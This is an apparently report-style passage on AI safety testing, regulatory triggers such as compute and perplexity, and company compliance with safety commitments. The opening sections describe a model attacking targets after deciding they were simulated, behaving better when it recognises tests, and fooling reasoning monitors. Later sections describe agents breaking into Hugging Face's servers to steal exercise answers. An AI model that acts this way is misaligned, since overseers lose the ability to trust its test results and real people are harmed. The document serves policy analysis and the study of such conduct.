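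AISI replayed the situation in a simulated copy of the exercise to find out whether the model had thought the whole thing was a simulation, which might excuse its behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often concluded that its targets were part of the exercise, but for invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced behaviour in other companies' models. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it believes it is in a simulation.

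Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks could come from better training or from better recognition of tests, which have very different implications for safety. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the cause.

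Anthropic ran into the same difficulty when it studied four earlier incidents in which its models had reached real systems because a testing partner had mistakenly left an internet connection open. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which happened to be true. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, and the company had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

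### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers run n independent trials and the model never fails. If its true chance of failure per use is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set the 95% upper bound at the value of p that would make this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation works well when n is above about 30. For smaller n, the exact equation is better, and it gives the 28% for the space shuttle's nine safe flights. The table shows what the bound means for a model that people use a million times a day.

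| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failures | Failures a day that the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 uses | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 uses | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 uses | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 uses | 1 |

The right-hand column shows how many failures the trials cannot rule out, though the true number may be zero. A thousand failures a day might be tolerable if they were rude answers, but not if they were instructions for attacking a hospital. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

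Running three million trials is feasible if each is a short question, but far harder if each is a long task like the runs in Anthropic's four incidents, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours. At 20 hours each, even 3,000 runs would take 60,000 hours of a model's time. Testers can run many copies at once, but they also have to find the failures afterwards. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included the fourth incident. After finding that incident later, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for others.

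The formula also requires independent trials. If testers ask each of 100 questions 30 times, the 3,000 results may be little more informative than 100 independent ones. In the UK incident, one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so even separate runs were not independent.

Above all, the trials have to resemble real use. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises a share a of them. Only the remaining trials provide information about its behaviour elsewhere, and the bound becomes

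p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − a))

If the model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests, only 300 are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises to 1 in 100, or up to 10,000 failures a day at a million uses. If it recognises all of them, a clean record proves nothing about real use. Both cases assume the worst, that the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, and testers usually don't know whether it does. Attackers create a similar problem, because they search for the requests that make a model fail and then repeat them.

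### Consequences for rules

Tests can prove that a danger exists much more easily than they can prove that it doesn't. A model that completes an attack in a test is capable of that attack, but even a hundred failed attempts may only mean that the testers lacked time or skill. A rule that requires safeguards after a worrying result therefore has a firmer basis than one that permits a release after tests find no danger.

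A rule that responds only to worrying results gives developers a reason not to look hard for them. Legislators can weaken this incentive by requiring independent testers or making developers disclose how many trials they ran, under what conditions, and which abilities they tried to draw out. They can also require new tests after a major update.

### Computing power, test scores and perplexity as triggers

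A rule also needs a measurement that determines which models it applies to. Laws mostly use computing power, and safety frameworks mostly use test results. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

| Trigger | When the developer knows it | What it can miss | How a developer might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Before training starts | Better methods that need less computing power | Train more efficiently |
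| Scores on safety tests | After training | Abilities that testers did not draw out | Test briefly or choose easy tests |
| Perplexity | During the first stage of training | Abilities that come from later training | Change how the model processes text |

Computing power is simple to measure and known early, which is why the EU and California use it to set thresholds, but it is becoming a worse guide to ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Developers also now need less computing power to reach the same ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took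 fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. If his figure includes every stage of training, those models fall below California's threshold, although they are among the most capable in the world.

A model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text during pretraining, before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's alternative, perplexity, measures only what the model learned in pretraining. The model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the correct token, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 25% gives 1.39. Log-perplexity is the average loss over a long text that the model has not seen before, and lower is better.

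In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's own figures and argued that developers should use perplexity in shared safety standards. He suggested "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader appeal for such limits (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

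The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability its models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but log-perplexity does not indicate what they will be.

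Perplexity has two advantages as a measure of AI progress. An employee of the testing organisation METR, speaking in a personal capacity, points out in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that, unlike computing power, it reflects improvements in training methods. Lorica observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that it has also remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete.

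Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared it with a score that combines many benchmarks, like the research group Epoch AI's index. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first, according to a Chinese news report on the exchange, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's own perplexity figures support him, as Don't Worry About the Vase points out that they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

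Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. Part of the problem is that models split text into tokens differently. Suppose a model's total loss on a page is 100. If its software splits the page into 125 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.80, but with 110 tokens it is 0.91. The model predicts the page equally well in both cases, yet the gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a more extreme example. A developer could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite.

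Kaplan's third worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach a model bad behaviour. He says flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. The evidence for this is mixed, since Anthropic's investigation of its four incidents found no definite cause for Mythos 5's faulty reasoning.

Larsen and colleagues accept much of this criticism but still favour a limit on perplexity. They argue that gaps in the proposal make it incomplete rather than harmful, that auditors would probably notice blatant cheating, and that companies could add further limits later. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. Those methods could leak to competitors, or produce a sudden jump in ability once the limit ended, so they would also restrict research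 on such methods. They point out that Pachocki did not say who would judge whether a company had complied.

Kaplan would use perplexity alongside measures of a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These other measures are more closely related to the dangers than perplexity is, but outsiders may struggle to check them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A law triggered by such measures would have to give a regulator access to the evidence the public could not see.

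OpenAI and Anthropic would both be bound by any limit they agreed on, so neither is a neutral judge of how to measure it. Their exchange suggests that a single trigger is unlikely to be enough. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had already argued that regulation would become harder as progress depended less on pretraining, and recommended more transparency and a search for other technical bottlenecks that regulators could watch. A law could use computing power to decide which developers must report, and test results to decide which models need safeguards. A mistake in the computing-power trigger would then result only in some paperwork, as Casper and colleagues argued about registration.

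### Safety cases and better tests

Defenders of testing can point to dangers it has already found. After Anthropic learned that Mythos Preview could detect severe flaws in every major web browser and operating system, it gave the unreleased model to selected organisations so they could secure their software. OpenAI slowed its work in August partly because of early evidence of Astra's hacking ability. Even the UK incident revealed the models' behaviour to people who could investigate it and publish their findings.

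They can also reply that nobody has to rely on tests alone. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by several kinds of evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that it would rarely misuse such an ability if it had one, and that monitoring would stop most misuse. OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026, along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

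Combining test results with monitoring can greatly lower the estimated risk. Suppose 3,000 trials without misbehaviour show that a model misbehaves in at most 1 of every 1,000 uses, and a monitor stops 99% of these cases. The limit falls to 1 in 100,000. At a million uses a day, that means at most 10 failures instead of 1,000. But this holds only if the monitor remains that reliable when the model misbehaves. If it missed half of these cases, up to 500 failures a day would remain. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident it studied, because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, did catch the behaviour reliably.

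A safety case also needs a critical reader. Larsen and colleagues consider a promise to write a convincing safety case easier to game than a limit on perplexity, since a company can always produce an argument. An independent reviewer with access to the underlying evidence would make such a promise harder to game.

The tests can also improve. AISI now requires staff to justify giving a model internet access. It is also introducing monitoring that can block unauthorised actions during a test, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic has added tests of the situations its earlier checks missed, though it still regards designing tests that represent real use as an unsolved research problem.

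The roadmap on the OECD's website, which expresses its authors' opinions and not the OECD's official position, proposes five steps:

- balance standard tests with ones that suit different languages, cultures and uses
- test models throughout their life, including after release
- train qualified examiners and find better ways to explain results
- adapt tests to each company's role, since a business that builds on a model faces different risks from its developer
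- involve industry, governments, researchers and civil society in designing the tests.

Testing after release would address several of the weaknesses, because it would cover updates and could draw on evidence from real use. The other steps are sensible but general, and the roadmap does not specify how many trials are enough, what result should stop a release or who should decide. Standard tests make it easier to compare developers and countries, but once the questions are public, developers can train their models on them and models may learn to recognise them. A regulator would have to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly, while still convincing companies that the tests were fair.

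## Whether companies and regulators carry out what was agreed

AI companies have made public promises about safety since 2023, and California and the EU have turned some of those promises into legal duties. Researchers have scored how well companies keep the voluntary promises. Outsiders know much less about how well companies meet the legal duties, which are newer and partly involve confidential reports.

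### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. These included having outsiders probe their models for flaws and protecting the models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect threats from insiders. Two researchers applied the tests to each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI passed 25 of the 30 tests (83%) and Apple passed 4 (13%).

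Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, but the company scores they describe fit only the lower figure.) The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. The best average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated images and sound, but half the companies had no models that make such content and automatically got full marks, worth 4 of their 30 points.

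A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had mostly not promised to publish any, and one with excellent security might have good reason to say little about it. In other respects the scoring was generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms hides sexual exploitation from detection. The scores also can't show what the commitments changed, because nobody scored the companies beforehand. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they might have done so without the commitments, since it is good practice and also advertises the models.

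Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments let the public check whether companies keep them. The White House Accord of September 2026 only partly meets this recommendation, because its outside auditors report to a committee of each company's board.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

Twenty companies eventually signed the commitments that governments secured at the 2024 Seoul summit. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. By late 2025 eight of the twenty had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included the Chinese developers MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI.

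Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the twelve frontier safety frameworks that existed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They expect a framework to explain how the developer looks for risks, how much risk it will accept, what safeguards it will use, and who makes and checks the decisions. The framework should centre on if-then rules that each pair a warning sign with a required level of protection. For instance, a developer might state that if a model doubles novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task, it will not release the model until its filters stop 99% of requests for help with that task.

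The researchers scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The table also shows what a company would score if it copied its peers' best practice on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
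| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Setting limits on risk | 17% | 39% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

Most of the frameworks had almost nothing on how to discover new kinds of danger. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable, and they often relied on words such as "severe". On the loss of control over a model, they mostly described research the developer hoped to do. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many said only that the company "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, so nobody could later prove that the company had broken a commitment.

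The scores are low partly because the benchmark, which one of the study's authors had helped develop, is demanding and the field is much younger than aviation. Stelling and colleagues also scored documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The governance gap is the hardest to excuse, because appointing a risk officer or an auditor requires no scientific breakthrough.

### Revisions that readers can miss

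Developers often revise their frameworks. Anthropic, for example, had published nine versions by September 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from several developers, tracing 710 commitments from one version to the next. It then checked whether the developer's own account of each revision disclosed the material changes. For 64% of these changes, the account did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. It did not mention 30% of all material changes even in general terms.

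Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. An AI system did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed about a third of the results one by one. Repeated runs gave very similar answers, but a model can make the same mistake every time, and no second person checked the work. Zhu also counted any commitment that became both stronger and weaker as weakened, which raises the share of weakenings.

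California law gives a company 30 days to publish a materially changed framework and justify the change. Signatories of the EU's code of practice must send each update to the AI Office. Neither the law nor the code requires a list of what changed, and Zhu wants laws to require one. Writing the list would take companies little effort, since they already know what they edited.

### No shared plan for when prevention fails

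Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety frameworks concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if one happened. A framework may state when the developer will stop a release, but not whom it will call if a model copies itself to another company's servers. Mengesha thinks companies underinvest in such planning because everyone benefits from it, while the company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the cost. Other fields have dealt with this by agreeing on procedures in advance. International health rules, for example, require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time.

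Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. Independent experts would write scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, power companies and agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, when, and with what resources. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

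The paper is an argument by analogy and does not test whether a registry would work. But an attack in July 2026 illustrates the problem. During an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The site noticed the break-in and stopped it without help, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED, and OpenAI realised only days later that its test was the source. An agreed way to raise the alarm might have shortened that delay, but only once OpenAI's own monitoring had caught the problem.

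### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, which go beyond frameworks to include tests before release, whistleblower protection and harm that products have already caused. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June from public sources and a questionnaire, which five of the companies answered. Seven specialists graded the areas they knew best from A+ to F and decided for themselves how much each indicator counted. The institute then averaged their grades.

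| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Only the top four and xAI had published frameworks. The graders found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable alternative. The erosion matters most for the pause pledges, because they were the part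 of the frameworks closest to a substantive rule.

The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and several graders are prominent advocates of regulation. Its largest donation, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, gave it $10 million in 2015. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute organised. Another is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute, but two indicators out of 37 can't explain a gap as wide as the one between Anthropic and Mistral.

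The graders also had to take companies' statements as true, so companies partly earn their grades on the index by being open. Grades are also hard to compare between editions. Four of the eight companies in the previous edition received lower grades this time, but the institute had added indicators on military use and major safety incidents.

### California's law in its first year

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, has applied since January 2026. Developers publish their frameworks but send the most revealing information to the state. Cal OES, the governor's emergency office, confidentially receives reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. The law exempts both from public records requests (SB 53 text, on the legal site Counsel Stack). According to CalMatters (2025), legislators and the governor can receive incident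 reports, possibly with parts removed.

In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation, claiming that OpenAI had released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reports. SB 53 lets the state penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but sets no standard for how strict that framework must be. This makes a vague promise legally safer than a precise one, so the law may encourage the weakness that Stelling and colleagues criticised.

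The July attack on Hugging Face was a more serious test. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part, essentially to steal the answers to a cybersecurity exercise. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most of the law's categories require actual harm, such as death or injury. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

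Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That bill would have required reports of some events that raised the risk of critical harm without causing it, so it might have covered the attack. OpenAI now also wants a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also help OpenAI by hindering competitors. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a duty to report near misses would give the state information it lacks.

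There appears to have been no public penalty or lawsuit under SB 53 by early December 2026, but this is only weak evidence that companies are complying. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", so the attorney general must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion. Officials may also be investigating in private. More information should come soon, because from 1 January 2027 the emergency office must publish an annual summary of incidents and the attorney general must produce a separate annual report, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

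Much of the law still depends on how officials apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, lists choices that will shape the law for years, including which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) finds little guidance on what the summaries of internal use should contain, and suggests covering a model's abilities, its uses, its safeguards and who is in charge of it. Without clearer guidance, a company could meet its duty with a page of generalities. This gap matters because the Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI, before any release.

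### The European Commission's new powers

The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can also demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Completing a case within four months would be unusually fast. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings under the EU's Digital Services Act, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. So the number of fines so far is a poor measure of how firmly the Commission will enforce the AI Act.

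Signatures on the EU's code of practice are a poor measure too. Mistral signed it, yet the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from the company. Meta refused to sign in 2025 but has since published a fuller framework. Mistral has not necessarily broken its word, because the code only requires signatories whose models pose a systemic risk to give their frameworks to the AI Office, not to publish them. As in California, outsiders cannot see much of the evidence they would need to judge compliance.

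### Compliance, conduct and harm

The Hugging Face attack shows how a company can comply with a law that does nothing to prevent such harm. According to the state, OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, so it could comply without doing so. In August, it voluntarily paused training and tightened monitoring.

The lagging developers offer mixed evidence on whether the new laws have changed conduct. The Future of Life Institute reports that five developers, including Meta and xAI, published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's index, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute found nothing in xAI's procedures linking the crossing of a danger threshold to a decision about release, so the deadlines may have led xAI to write more without changing how it makes release decisions. The index's evidence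 ends in early June, only five months after SB 53 took effect, which is too soon to look for any reduction in harm.

Anthropic keeps separate documents for its voluntary commitments and its legal duties, which allows a direct comparison. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, while its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it has revised several times since December 2025, sets out how it meets its legal duties.

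| | Voluntary policy | Legal compliance framework |
|---|---|---|
| How readers learn of changes | A marked-up copy of every revision since version 2.2 | A list of changes, with a promise to justify material ones within 30 days |
| Can readers check the account? | Yes, against the full text | No, because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions |
| Can Anthropic weaken it? | Yes, and it has weakened its pledge to pause | Yes, but it must still meet the law's minimum |

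Zhu traced one of the marked-up copies in full and found that it showed all five material changes. The voluntary document is therefore easier to check than the legal one, but Anthropic was free to weaken the most important promise in it. The law makes it harder for a company to abandon its duties altogether, but in California those duties are mostly to disclose information. A company with two documents can also make ambitious promises in one and accept legal liability mainly for the other.

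### What regulators can see and stop

| Authority | Access to models | Power to halt a release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can require it | Yes | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's emergency office and attorney general | None; they receive reports | None in SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | By agreement with companies | None | None |
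| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | By agreement with companies | None | None |

The American government did halt two of Anthropic's models in June, but it used export controls to do so.

Legal powers are of little use without people who can interpret the evidence. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, and only some of them work on frontier models. Even skilled staff can be slow to notice problems. Britain's institute, one of the most experienced public testers, took three days to notice the unauthorised activity in its July 2026 tests. Regulators and companies also recruit from the same small group of specialists. One writer of Ziosi's report has since joined California's emergency office, another has gone to Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but they also give officials a reason to stay on good terms with companies that might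 later employ them.

### An assessment of 24 countries

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares how well prepared 24 countries are to manage the risks of advanced AI. Academics from China and Britain led the work for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Using public information up to 31 August 2026, the researchers rated each country from S (best) to D on 22 indicators. They treated an S or an A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements".

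| Arrangement | Share of countries rated S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating technical standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Under 40% |
| Sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
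| Controlling the deployment of risky systems | About a fifth |

Only about six of the 24 countries have a stable system for reporting incidents, and about five can reliably control deployment. Governments have made more progress on writing standards than on finding out whether anyone follows them.

The ratings follow a checklist. To earn an A for incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report, and published records since 2024 of incidents that officials handled. The last condition sensibly separates working systems from unused rules, but a government that handles reports in confidence can look like one that handles none. The A for deployment controls is harder to interpret because it requires an authority to have taken steps since 2024 to suspend, withdraw or restrict a system, so a country with strong powers and no reason to use them can get a B at most.

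The researchers warn that they may have missed arrangements that governments don't publicise, and that their results are not a ranking. They also left out military AI. Staff from companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei contributed to the report, which rates countries rather than companies.

The assessment is also less independent of the other reviews than it looks. Zeng Yi, one of its leaders, is a grader for the AI Safety Index. Two of its contributors work for SaferAI, the organisation that scored the twelve frameworks and supplied the index's indicators on frameworks. All three reviews found independent checking to be weak, but they share people and ideas about good practice.
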